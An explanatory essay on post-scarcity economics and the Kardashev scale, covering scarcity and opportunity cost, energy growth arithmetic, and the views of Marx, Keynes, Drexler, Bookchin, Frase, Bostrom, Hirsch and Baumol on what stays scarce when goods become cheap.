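# Post-scarcity economics and the Kardashev scale as ways of thinking about transformative technologies

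## What are post-scarcity and the Kardashev scale, and what connects them?

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical economic condition in which most goods are so cheap to produce, and need so little labour, that nearly everyone can have them. People could easily meet their basic needs and many of their other wants, though most writers on the subject accept that some goods would stay scarce. Karl Marx and John Maynard Keynes both looked forward to something like this. More recent authors usually expect robots or self-copying machines to bring it about, given enough energy and raw material. The idea concerns people's access to goods, and there is no agreed figure for how much a society must produce.

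The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by the power they use. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astrophysicist, proposed it in 1964 as part of a calculation about radio signals from other stars. Astronomers now usually interpret the three classes as the power available to a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) and a galaxy (Type III), by which measure humanity falls short of Type I. A civilization's rank depends only on the power it uses, not on how rich its members are or how they divide what they make.

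A society could in principle achieve post-scarcity without ranking high on the Kardashev scale, or rank high without achieving it. A small, frugal population might have plenty for everyone while using modest power, and a vast industrial empire might still leave most of its people in want. The argument connecting the two ideas is that cheap energy makes production cheap, and cheap production makes goods plentiful. Judging that argument requires a few terms from economics and physics, most of which have narrower meanings there than in everyday speech.

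### Scarcity, cost and access

Since 1 July 2026, households in parts of Australia have been able to get free electricity for three hours around midday. They need a smart meter and have to opt in, and they can use up to 24 kilowatt-hours in the free period, according to the Energy Innovation Toolkit's *Solar Sharer Offer*, an Australian government guide. The offer exists because Australia now generates more solar power at midday than its grid can comfortably absorb (University of Queensland, 2026).

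Such electricity is scarce if using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it, according to the definition in Saylor Academy's open textbook *Defining Economics*. The textbook defines opportunity cost as the value of the best alternative given up. At noon on a bright day, when the grid has more power than it can place, running one more dishwasher takes electricity from no other use. The electricity is then close to a free good, the term for a good with no such trade-off. Its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is also close to zero, because the panels are already on the roofs and solar power needs no fuel. The panels and wires cost a great deal, but that sum stays the same when a household uses another kilowatt-hour. At seven in the evening, the same kilowatt-hour has to come from a battery, a dam or a gas plant, and it is scarce.

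Something free can still have an opportunity cost. If a household gets 24 kilowatt-hours for free and uses 20 to charge a car, it has four left for hot water.

Free goods are rarer than they look, and textbooks disagree even about air. Economic Futures' *Economics goods and free goods* uses air as its example of a free good, while Saylor Academy classes it as scarce because breathing competes with its use as a dump for exhaust and smoke. Gravity is a free good because one use of it doesn't compete with another. Outer space was free while people only looked at it, but became scarce when satellite operators began to compete for orbital slots. A new use can therefore make a free good scarce, and something like this may be happening to surplus electricity. In California and Texas, the number of hours with negative wholesale prices, when producers pay to have their power taken, fell in 2025. The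 IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* connects the fall with rising demand and the rapid spread of batteries. Batteries allow noon electricity to be saved for the evening, so using it at noon now has an opportunity cost.

Post-scarcity can therefore hardly mean the end of scarcity in the economist's sense. By the textbook test, virtually everything is scarce because using it one way means giving up other uses, and a society that finds more uses for things will have more to give up. Post-scarcity writers need to claim only that this sacrifice becomes too small to matter for most goods.

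They do need to be careful with the word "abundance", which can mean a low price, a large quantity or access for everyone, because one doesn't guarantee the others. The Australian offer gives households free electricity, but only up to 24 kilowatt-hours, after which they pay an off-peak rate, and only in New South Wales, South Australia and South East Queensland. The Australian Government's *Solar Sharer Offer* presents it as a way to share solar power with homes that have no panels. Retailers recover the cost by charging 1 to 4 cents more per kilowatt-hour at other times of day, so a household that signs up but cannot shift its washing or heating to midday could end up with a higher bill.

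Europe shows a wider gap between wholesale and household electricity prices. According to the IEA, wholesale prices in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were negative in about 6% of hours in 2025. Yet between 2019 and 2024, household electricity prices in the European Union rose by 36% on average, while the net earnings of a two-earner couple with two children rose by 25%. Network charges, taxes and fees make up a large share of the bill, and more solar power does not reduce them. Post-scarcity is fundamentally a claim about access, which low prices and large quantities help to provide but do not guarantee.

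### Energy, power and growth

Energy is the ability to do something, such as lift water or heat a room, and power is the rate at which people or machines use energy. The unit of energy is the joule, and one joule per second is a watt. According to Penn State's course notes *Unit Conversion*, a person who uses 2,000 food calories a day uses about 8 million joules, or roughly 100 watts, the same as an old-fashioned light bulb. A kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy, equal to 1,000 watts used for an hour. Spread over a day, the Australian household's 24 free kilowatt-hours average 1,000 watts, about the power of ten human bodies.

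For whole societies, power is a more convenient measure than energy because, as UBC's *Energy and Power* notes, large populations use energy continuously and at a fairly steady rate. It is usually measured in terawatts (trillions of watts). World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 billion billion joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Divided by the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is about 19 terawatts, or about 2,300 watts per person.

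The 19 terawatts are primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before the losses of turning it into electricity or fuel. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) explains that a coal plant converts about a third of the energy in its coal to electricity and loses the rest as heat, while a gas plant loses about half. In the Energy Institute's review, the research group Ember estimates that two thirds of the energy supplied across the whole system ends up as wasted heat. By that estimate, only about 6 of the 19 terawatts provide useful energy.

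Solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel, so statisticians have to choose how to count their output as primary energy. The Energy Institute used to count 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity as about 250, roughly the fuel energy a fossil plant would have needed to generate the same amount. It now counts them as 100. Under the present method, a country that replaces a coal plant with solar panels of equal output cuts the primary energy behind that electricity by about two thirds. Primary energy is therefore a slightly misleading measure of how much use people get from energy, because it can fall while that use stays the same.

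Astronomers compare civilizations' energy use in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, because the differences are so large. Humanity's energy system uses about eleven orders of magnitude more power than one human body. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses a common modern version of Kardashev's classes, which sets Types I, II and III at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts, and puts humanity at 0.73, where Type I is 1. Type I requires more than 500 times humanity's present power, so humanity has about 0.2% of what it needs, and Ventura (2026), in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn’t Describe Aliens. It Describes Us*, warns against reading 0.73 as 73% of the way there.

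Steady growth can close even a gap that large. A quantity that grows by r percent a year grows exponentially, meaning each year's increase is proportional to what is already there. It doubles in roughly 70/r years (the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.693). World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, which gives a doubling time of about 41 years. Nine doublings make a factor of 512, so at that rate humanity would reach 10^16 watts in around 370 years. It would take about 630 years at 1% a year and about 210 at 3%. That difference of two percentage points, which is well within the historical range of growth in energy use, moves the date by about four centuries.

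### The chain from energy to abundance

The reasoning that connects the Kardashev scale with post-scarcity has four links.

1. Humanity can go on enlarging its energy supply, and energy gets cheaper as it does so.
2. Cheap energy makes most goods cheap to produce, since mining, farming, manufacturing and transport all need it, and so do the machines that replace human labour.
3. When most goods are cheap to produce, few of them stay scarce, and nearly everyone can have them.
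4. A civilization with more power and fewer scarce goods is more capable, so the power it uses is a fair measure of how far it has advanced.

Recent history gives the chain some support, but less than it first appears to. The Energy Institute reports that over the past 75 years, world energy demand grew six-fold, the world economy grew 14-fold, and average life expectancy rose from 47 years to 74. World population roughly tripled over the same period, so energy per person only about doubled, while output per person more than quadrupled. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than using more energy, such as better machines, better medicine, more schooling, and a shift towards services. The figures also don't show which of these trends drives the others.

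Each link can fail separately. Midday power in Australia partly satisfies the first, since it is plentiful and cheap at the source. It does much less for the second. A steel mill that ran only during three free hours a day would leave expensive equipment and trained staff idle for the other twenty-one, and energy is only one of its costs. European electricity bills show how the third can fail, since a fall in production costs may never reach the customer.

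It is unclear which way the fourth link, between energy use and technological capability, runs. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of the observable signs that technology might leave in space, treats energy use as perhaps the most important force driving a civilization's technological development. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* describes Kardashev's idea in reverse, with better technology creating a need for more power. Both may be true, with energy use and capability each increasing the other. But if the second effect is much stronger, a society that simply builds more power stations will raise its Kardashev rank without becoming much more capable.

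### Four uses of a framework

People use both post-scarcity and the Kardashev scale to classify, set an upper bound, forecast and name a goal. Each use needs different support, so an idea can be sound for one use but not for another.

Kardashev used his scale to classify civilizations by their power. In Bartels's *The Kardashev scale*, the astronomer Valentin Ivanov calls the classes "almost an afterthought" in a paper about whether radio contact between civilizations was technically feasible. For studying radio contact, it is enough that a civilization with more power can send a stronger signal. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) raises the objection that a civilization that squanders its energy gets the same rank as one that puts the same power to sophisticated use. This matters if the ranks are meant to measure achievement, but it hardly matters to an astronomer looking for signals, since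 wasted energy can be as visible as energy put to good use. Post-scarcity is harder to use as a classification because it has no threshold, so two people can agree on every fact about an economy and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

An upper bound can be calculated from physics, but a civilization may never reach it. Gurses divides a civilization's power by the energy needed for one elementary operation, such as setting a single bit in a computer, to get the number of operations per second it could perform if it used all its power for them. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, makes a similar calculation for artificial intelligence and includes the share of power that a society devotes to computing. Gurses estimates that data centres used only about 0.7% of humanity's energy supply in 2025. The 24 free kilowatt-hours in Australia similarly limit what a household can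 do for free, but they are little help in predicting what it will do. Post-scarcity also has limits, since even a fully automated factory needs energy and raw materials.

Forecasts need a reason to expect growth to continue, and this is their main difficulty. Kardashev assumed growth of about 1% a year, Ventura recounts, and calculated that humanity would command the power of a star in some 3,200 years and of a galaxy in some 5,800. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) extends the historical curve and predicts that humanity will use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth by 2600, the Sun's whole output by 4100 and the galaxy's by 5600. It also makes the much stronger claim that thermodynamics sets any long-lived technological society on this path, whatever its culture. An extrapolated curve cannot establish that. *Kardashev's Conundrum* compared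 the 1% model with six decades of data and found that the two diverged substantially. Growth of 1% a year from Kardashev's estimate of 4 terawatts in 1964 would give about 7 terawatts in 2025, but the actual figure was 19. Some of the gap may come from the starting estimate, but an error this large over sixty years makes the growth rate a poor basis for forecasts thousands of years ahead.

Elon Musk has said several times that humanity should become at least a Type II civilization. The Scientific American column objects that the scale is a crude guide to possible limits and a poor target, partly because fusion power, if it works, could probably meet any need now conceivable without anyone enclosing the Sun, and partly because the scale leaves out art, society and people's understanding of themselves. The fusion objection seems stronger, since it applies even to someone who cares only about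 material wealth. Post-scarcity is a better goal because people want food, warmth and free time for their own sake, while they want energy mostly for what it gets them. If nearly everyone could live well on far less than 10^16 watts, Type I would lose much of its appeal, but post-scarcity would be as desirable as before.

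## What have writers meant by a post-scarcity society?

The oldest account of a post-scarcity society that people still cite is mainly about free time. Karl Marx sketched it in his 1857–58 notebooks, the *Grundrisse*, in a passage that editors call *The Fragment on Machines*. Commentators applied the term "post-scarcity" to it much later. Writers since Marx have disagreed about what becomes plentiful, what makes it plentiful, and who decides how people share it.

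### Free time as wealth

Marx divided the working day into two parts. In the first, which he called necessary labour, workers produce enough to cover what they live on. The rest is surplus labour, and the employer keeps what it yields. In a twelve-hour day, for example, each part might take six hours. If a machine doubles what workers make in an hour, they cover what they live on in three hours instead of six. They could then go home after nine hours and still give the employer six. But the employer bought the machine to get more surplus labour, so the day stays at twelve hours and the employer's part rises to nine. Marx concluded that privately owned machinery reduces the labour each product needs without freeing the workers' time. He thought it even made people work longer than they had with the crudest tools.

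Marx thought that in a highly mechanized factory the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator", and output depends far more on science and machinery than on hours worked. Employers still measure wealth in hours of labour. He expected this conflict to grow until workers took over the surplus for themselves. After that, people's needs would determine the amount of necessary labour, output would grow quickly, and everyone would have more free time. Wealth would then mean disposable time. He approvingly quotes an 1821 pamphlet that calls a nation truly wealthy when people work six hours a day rather than twelve.

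Work does not disappear in this account. Marx rejects the hope of Charles Fourier, a French utopian writer, that labour could turn into play. He also says little here about who would distribute the goods. He later described a society in which people give according to their abilities and take according to their needs, in the *Critique of the Gotha Program*. The article *Marx against Marx* argues that the passage on machines is mainly about fixed capital, such as machinery, and is out of step with the rest of his thought. The passage is weak evidence that Marx predicted full automation, but it does support the more modest claim that machines can shorten everyone's working day if the people who operate them also decide what happens to the time saved.

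John Maynard Keynes expected a similar result without a revolution. He published *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) early in the Depression, and asked in it what economic life would be like a hundred years later. His starting point was compound growth. By his estimate, the standard of living in the civilized parts of the world had at most doubled in the four thousand years before 1700, but since then capital and technology had both been growing on top of their own past growth. As an illustration he took the £40,000 that Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder of 1580. At 3.25% a year, he wrote, it would have grown to £4 billion by 1930, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (Strictly, 3.25% for 350 years gives about £2.9 billion. Reaching £4 billion takes 3.34%, so less than a tenth of a percentage point is worth a billion pounds over that period.)

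Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in 2030 as in 1930. He noted that capital growing by 2% a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he judged that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. His prediction requires growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year, a fairly ordinary rate for an industrial economy.

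People eight times richer might still want more, so Keynes distinguished two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying them lifts them above others. Relative needs may be insatiable, but he thought absolute needs would soon be satisfied enough that people would prefer to spend their energy on something other than economic gain. Unless major wars or population growth used up the increase in wealth, he expected the struggle for subsistence to be over, or nearly over, within a hundred years.

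Keynes's argument depends on absolute needs having a limit, and he gives little support for this. Someone with pneumonia wants antibiotics whether or not the neighbours have them, so by his test this is an absolute need. Yet patients could not get antibiotics in 1930. Inventions can therefore create new absolute needs while growth is satisfying the old ones. His argument is stronger for food and warmth, because one person can use only so much of them.

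Keynes's essay is mostly remembered for its fifteen-hour week. He thought people used to working would be unhappy with nothing to do, so he suggested three-hour shifts to spread the remaining work as widely as possible. Readers often mistake the fifteen hours for an estimate of how much work production would require. Living standards have since risen about as much as he expected, but working hours have fallen much less. Keynes said very little about distribution. He expected larger and larger groups of people to escape economic necessity, and he expected society to drop the customs that reward money-making once it no longer needed them to build up capital.

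### Machines that copy themselves

Keynes relied on a century of gradual improvement. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed a much faster route in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects, including more assemblers, by guiding molecules into place. Nobody has made such a machine. In Drexler's example, a device copies itself in a thousand seconds and each copy does the same. The number of devices would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 68 billion.

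A machine that can copy itself removes labour from its own cost as well as from the cost of its products. Adrian Bowyer, who started the RepRap project to develop a self-copying 3-D printer, has argued that competition will keep the price of such machines low, whatever their size. Anyone who owns one can make another and sell it, so if the price is well above the cost of materials and energy, other owners will undercut it until only a small profit is left. The same competition then lowers the price of everything the machine can make.

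Suppose a machine takes materials and energy worth *m* to build and turns out *N* items before it wears out, and each item takes materials and energy worth *g*. Competition pushes the price of an item towards

*g* + *m*/*N*.

A machine that costs $1,000 to build and makes 10,000 items adds ten cents to the price of each. An ordinary factory also spreads the cost of its equipment over many products, but that cost includes the wages of the people who built the equipment and of those who built their tools. Self-copying machines would eliminate all these wages.

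The argument gives no reason for *g* to fall. A gold ring would still cost at least as much as the gold in it, and a product that takes a lot of energy to make would be cheap only if energy were cheap. The formula also leaves out land, design and waste disposal. The abundance described here is of manufactured objects, particularly those made from common materials.

The market decides the distribution, provided that every owner is free to make and sell copies. A patent or a safety law could prevent that. Drexler warned that replicators out of control might destroy life on Earth, and that risk would give governments a strong reason to restrict copying. The more powerful the machine, the less likely governments are to allow the free competition that would make its products cheap.

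### Who controls the machines

Fifteen years before Drexler's book, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin put control at the centre of his version of post-scarcity. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Bookchin (1971) argued that the technology for abundance already existed in machines that made other machines and computers that calculated better than people. He thought this technology could supply food, shelter, clothing and many luxuries without grinding toil, and that scarcity persisted because the social order depended on it. In the book's title essay, Bookchin (1968) wrote that people once had to endure scarcity, whereas now "it has to be enforced".

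Bookchin wanted to abolish private property and the state, distribute goods by need, rotate jobs, and have factory committees run production under the control of workers' assemblies. He also wanted technology to serve the balance of nature, a theme of his earlier essay *Towards a Liberatory Technology* (1965). He included these social changes in his definition of post-scarcity, so a society with plenty of goods and the same bosses would not qualify. He thought that equating post-scarcity with a large supply of goods was like regarding a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals.

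Bookchin's own figures make it doubtful that abundance for all had arrived. He says the United States produced more than half the world's goods with little more than 5% of the world's people. American output per person would then have been roughly ten times the world average, so dividing the world's goods equally would have left Americans with about a tenth of what they produced. He could reply that much of this output was waste, such as weapons and throwaway bottles, and that people could live well on far less. That is plausible for food and shelter, but much less so for the luxuries he also promised.

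In his essay *Four Futures* (2011), Peter Frase assumes that automation has made human labour unnecessary. He then asks whether energy and materials are plentiful, and whether people share them as equals or an elite controls them. The answers combine to give four possible futures.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful energy and materials** | Communism: people take what they need and do the work they find fulfilling | Rentism: owners of designs charge a fee for every copy |
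| **Scarce energy and materials** | Socialism: everyone gets an allowance of energy and resources to use | Exterminism: an elite lives in comfort and no longer needs anyone else |

Rentism is the most useful of the four for judging the argument about self-copying machines. Frase borrows *Star Trek*'s replicator, a device that makes any object on demand, and supposes that a company licenses both the device and the pattern for each object. Captain Picard then has to pay the owner of the tea pattern for every cup of Earl Grey. The marginal cost of a cup is almost zero, but the law prevents competitors from driving the price down.

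A weakness of this system is that people without jobs cannot pay the fees. Frase expects some work to remain for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, though machines could take over much of that too. The owners as a group would then need to give their customers money, perhaps as a guaranteed income, but each owner would prefer the others to pay for it. He also suggests that the rich might hire servants they did not need, for status.

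In Frase's socialism, nobody has to work, but consumption is limited. Everyone receives an income as a right and spends it on tradable permits to use a certain amount of energy and raw material. The government plans total consumption to stay within what the Earth can sustain, and individuals decide what to make with their share.

Frase calls his futures simplified types and says that abundance and equality are both matters of degree. The two are also related. An energy supply that lets a million people live like billionaires may fall far short of doing the same for ten billion, so whether a society counts as having enough depends partly on how many people it intends to supply, and to what standard. Frase half acknowledges this when he describes exterminism as a communism for the few.

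Manu Saadia, who wrote *Trekonomics* (2016) about the economics of *Star Trek*, puts more weight on politics than Frase does. He regards post-scarcity as a way of organizing society rather than a level of wealth. In a conversation in the magazine *Strange Horizons*, McCormack, Saadia and Bhatia (2023) discuss how different societies in the series use the same machine, the replicator. The Federation lets everyone use replicators freely. The Ferengi, a species of merchants, use them to sell goods that cost almost nothing to make. The Cardassians have replicators but still strip-mine a conquered planet. Saadia concludes that the Federation made a political choice to treat most things as public goods. In remarks to *Wired* that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* reproduces, he says that more gadgets will not bring about post-scarcity.

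A television series is not evidence of what real societies would do, but it is still true that a low cost of production does not determine who gets the product. Saadia's real examples are less convincing. He lists roads, GPS, Wikipedia and the communal fish traps of Polynesia as public goods, which he defines as things that everyone can use without getting in each other's way. GPS fits that definition well, but fish and tea from a replicator do not, because nobody else can have what one person eats or drinks. Such goods become free to all only if someone keeps producing enough of them. A society can choose to share what it has, but if Keynes was right about living standards, no way of organizing a society before 1700 could have given everyone plenty.

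In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, production is fully automatic, money has no use, and superintelligent machines called Minds decide how to run society. This relieves people of planning as well as labour, and raises the question of what they would have left to do.

### What is left to do

Keynes expected this to be a hard problem because he thought evolution had shaped human instincts for the struggle to subsist, so solving the economic problem would deprive people of their "traditional purpose". He feared a general nervous breakdown, and saw early signs of it in the boredom of well-to-do wives in Britain and America and the aimlessness of the idle rich. These examples are weak evidence, because both groups lived in societies that mainly respected other kinds of people, and leisure might feel quite different if everyone had it.

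Keynes did not entirely regret this loss, because he thought many people were already too purposive, always sacrificing the present for some later gain. He wrote that the peoples who kept alive "the art of life itself" would be the ones to enjoy abundance. He also thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the problem much further by separating two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid jobs, and people fill their days with exercise, study, hobbies and bringing up children. In deep redundancy, technology makes these activities pointless too, at least as means to an end. A drug keeps people as fit as exercise would, a change to the brain gives them the knowledge they would get from study, and a robot looks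 after a child better than its parents can. Keynes's fifteen-hour week helps only with shallow redundancy, because deep redundancy would not leave even fifteen hours of useful work to share.

Keynes and Bostrom also differ about what kind of problem this is. Keynes thinks it is mostly one of habit, which people might outgrow over a few generations. Technology as advanced as Bostrom imagines could remove boredom directly, so the nervous breakdown Keynes feared would be among the easier things to cure. It would still be unclear whether a life can have purpose when nothing in it needs doing. Bostrom thinks such a life can still be very good, through pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People can also set themselves goals that only their own effort will meet. For example, a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole but would gain nothing by carrying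 it there.

Other people can also give us reasons to do things ourselves. If a woman asks her brother to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice cannot take his place, because she wants him to sing. Keynes wrote that life in the age of leisure would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, and lamented how few people could sing. On Bostrom's view, a talent for singing matters much less in such a case than Keynes supposed.

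Deep redundancy requires far more than cheap goods. A society with a replicator in every kitchen could still need parents, teachers and exercise. Most versions of post-scarcity therefore leave people with something like Keynes's problem. Bostrom's problem arises only if technology also does much more than supply goods.

### Three definitions

Writers have used the word "post-scarcity" for conditions that differ greatly in how much they require.

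A post-scarcity society can mean one in which everyone has enough food, shelter and other necessities, and getting them takes little labour. This is close to what Keynes meant by solving the economic problem, and it is the material part of what Bookchin wanted. Frase's socialism would also qualify, even though it rations energy. The definition allows a great deal of scarcity beyond basic needs, and its main difficulty is deciding how much people need.

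Some writers mean a society in which people can have almost any ordinary product for little or nothing. Drexler's assemblers and Bowyer's printers are meant to make this possible, and Frase's communism and Saadia's account of the Federation describe it. It requires much more production than meeting basic needs, yet it does not guarantee that everyone's needs are met. A sick person may need nursing more than any object, and a free house is of limited use without land to put it on. Econlib (2017) reports a remark by the economist Paul Krugman that people spend only about 30% of their income on goods and the rest on services, which a replicator cannot provide. If every good became free and nothing else changed, a household that spends this way would still face 70% of its bills. Robots would also have to do most service work before the result felt much like post-scarcity.

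A post-scarcity society could mean one in which nobody ever has to give up one thing to have another. This would end scarcity as economists define it, and hardly any proponent claims it. Frase comes closest when he writes that cheap energy, automation and recycling together would let society leave behind "the economy" as a way of managing scarcity, but he soon adds that reputation and esteem will always be scarce.

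Making all goods free would not achieve this last condition. Someone who could have any object they wanted still could not spend the same evening both at a concert and at home with a friend. Different people's wants also conflict, since two people may want the same house or want to lead the same orchestra. Economists who object that something will always be scarce are right, but this does not refute the claim that everyone could have enough to eat, or that most goods could be nearly free. Frase discusses Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, in which material scarcity is over and people compete for reputation instead. Reputation determines, among other things, who runs the attractions at Walt Disney World.

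## What stays scarce when most goods become cheap?

Many economists would say that nearly everything stays scarce, for a reason that goes back to *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) by the British economist Lionel Robbins. The essay described economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Robbins began with a man living alone who divides his day between work and rest. The man wants both income and leisure, but he has too little of either and can spend each hour on only one, so he has to choose. Without a choice, there is nothing for economics to study. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, Robbins wrote, but people who could neither trade it nor save it had no decision to make.

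Scarcity in this sense depends on what people want as well as on what exists. Bad eggs are probably rarer than good ones, but they aren't scarce because nobody wants them. Robbins gives the example of half-finished guns in the British munitions industry on 11 November 1918. They were wealth at 10.55 that morning and a nuisance ten minutes later, though the metal had not changed. Scarcity could in principle end if people came to want so little that there was enough of everything. Robbins called its existence an "empirical accident", meaning that it is a fact about the world rather than a truth of logic.

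Even when most goods are cheap, the limits on time make scarcity very hard to escape. Someone who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician, but learns too slowly to master both in the time available, has to give up part of one ambition. Attention is even more limited, because a parent can sit with two children and listen properly to only one.

Post-scarcity writers can accept all this, because few of them promise an end to scarcity in Robbins's sense. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects that land, minerals, energy, human attention, care and trusted institutions may all remain scarce even after machines can do most intellectual work. Ruan's argument requires only that productive intelligence become much less scarce, enough to upset current wages and prices. Robbins had already agreed in 1932 that machines had reduced the share of productive power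 devoted to basic material needs. He denied only that prices, costs and incomes were becoming less important.

Robbins's objection does not refute the smaller claim, but that claim may be too small to be interesting. Suppose everything a factory can make became free, and people then competed harder than ever for homes, schools and nurses. Whether that counts as post-scarcity depends on how much of life what remains scarce makes up, and whether it gets cheaper or more expensive as everything else becomes plentiful.

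### Land, rank and the best jobs

Factories can make more cars but not more coastline. The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory on this contrast in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional good". *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good whose supply can grow little or not at all, at least for some years, without a loss of quality. Hirsch's examples include old master paintings, access to the seashore, suburban land, leadership jobs and holiday spots that few tourists have found. He drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who had distinguished wealth that everyone could possess from "oligarchic" wealth that most people never could, such as a home in the most desirable part of New York.

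Most economists now use Hirsch's term differently. Following Robert Frank, they call a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, as with a fancy diamond or a top job. This definition includes housing in general, even though builders can add to it, but excludes goods in fixed supply that people value for themselves. Beach houses, for example, are in fixed supply, but a family may live in one simply because they like the sea. As Tyssedal points out, people with no interest in status would still have to compete for such goods. Ending envy would therefore leave much of the competition in place, and Keynes's relative needs explain only part of what stays scarce.

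Hirsch described what can happen when more people want such a good than can have it. Sometimes they crowd in and spoil it, as when a new suburb cuts off an older one from the countryside that attracted its residents. If property rights or planning rules limit entry, the good goes to the highest bidder. A family's chance of getting it then depends on its rank in the income distribution, so if everyone's income triples, the same families get the same beach houses at a higher price. People compete for leadership jobs through qualifications instead. If thirty people want three posts and each studies for two more years to get ahead, the posts may well go to the same three people, even though the group has spent sixty more years studying.

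Two of Hirsch's sons, Donald and Philip, looked back at his book after 25 years in *Note Biografiche*. Donald noted that a better-educated workforce can make a whole economy more productive, even if some people collect more qualifications than their jobs require. He also gave toys as an example of competition over goods that factories can make in any quantity. Between 1968 and 1995, the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their real spending on children's toys, while the poorest fifth hardly increased theirs. Donald thinks children's possessions are positional goods, and that anyone who visits a school playground can see this. If so, cheaper toys will not by themselves make it cheap to keep up with other children.

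Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch was too pessimistic. The limits are often looser than they look, because people in a growing economy create new companies, universities and seaside towns, each with its own best jobs and streets, although there will never be a house in the Hamptons for everyone. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a Statistics Norway discussion paper, argues that price effects could outweigh the tendency Hirsch expected for people to compete harder for status as they get richer. Average status cannot rise, so if everyone gets richer and bids for it, each step up in rank may become so expensive that people prefer to buy something else.

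### Raw materials and legal limits

In the 1970s the Club of Rome warned that growth would exhaust key resources. Donald Hirsch judges that resource limits mattered less than the group predicted, because people got better at extracting materials and learned to use less of them. The side effects of using materials have become a bigger constraint. If governments agree to cap carbon emissions, for example, the right to emit becomes a good in fixed supply, and they have to decide who gets it. They could give each country permits in proportion to its population and let countries trade them. That would be a fair start, but poorer countries would probably sell many of their permits because they have more urgent uses for the money.

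Emissions caps create scarcity deliberately to prevent harm, and patents and copyright do so to pay inventors and authors. Like the replicator licences in Frase's rentism, patents and copyright can keep a price far above the cost of making another copy. A legislature could end this scarcity at any time, unlike a shortage of coastline, but it would then need another way to pay for new drugs, such as taxes. Cheap artificial intelligence might lower the cost of inventing drugs, but trials would still take patients and time.

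Law can also make a natural scarcity worse. A city's land is limited, but taller buildings fit more homes on it, so a rule against them makes homes scarcer than the shortage of land alone would.

Free copies sometimes leave out the most valuable part of the original. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put its course materials online for anyone to use, it emphasised that they were not the same as an MIT education. Places at the university and its teachers' attention stayed scarce even after the lecture notes became abundant.

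### Why live music gets dearer

Attention is expensive partly because other things have become cheap. *Unbalanced Growth*, a 1967 paper by the economist William Baumol, explains why with the example of a half-hour horn quintet. Performing it takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and neither critics nor audiences would want them to rush through it in ten minutes.

Suppose musicians and factory workers both earn $20 an hour, and a factory worker makes ten cups an hour. The labour in a cup costs $2, and the labour in a half-hour performance by a quintet costs $50, as much as the labour in 25 cups. Factories then become ten times as productive, and wages there rise tenfold to $200 an hour. Musicians have to earn about as much, or they will leave for the factories. The labour in a cup still costs $2, but the labour in the performance now costs $500, as much as in 250 cups.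 The performance has become more expensive only because factory work has become more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

A society can usually afford Baumol's disease. Performing the quintet still takes two and a half hours of labour, so people as a group can have as many concerts as before and ten times as many cups. The disease hurts people whose incomes don't keep up with wages, such as pensioners on a fixed income. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in *Intereconomics*, discusses what can be done when rising inequality makes personal services too expensive for the poor. If machines took most jobs and the gains went to a few owners, many more people would be in that position.

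American data fit this pattern. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices rose and output fell in technologically stagnant industries relative to the others. Baumol warned against dividing work too sharply into stagnant and improving kinds, since hardly any work is immune to improvement. For example, jet airliners saved professors much travel time, even though their seminars took as long as before.

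### Output and its weakest links

Three economists, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine Baumol's idea with a model of automation. Their economy consists of many tasks, none of which can easily replace another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. In a simple case of their formula, where half the tasks are automated, *X* is the amount of machine work on each automated task, and *H* is the amount of human work on each of the others, output is

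*Y* = 2*XH* / (*X* + *H*).

With one unit of each, output is 1. Raising *X* to 10 gives an output of 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 gives 1.998. However good the machines become, output never reaches 2 unless people do more or take on fewer tasks. When *X* is 1,000, the human tasks receive 99.9% of all income because the automated ones cost almost nothing. Whatever is both essential and hard to improve therefore limits growth. In a later essay, *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

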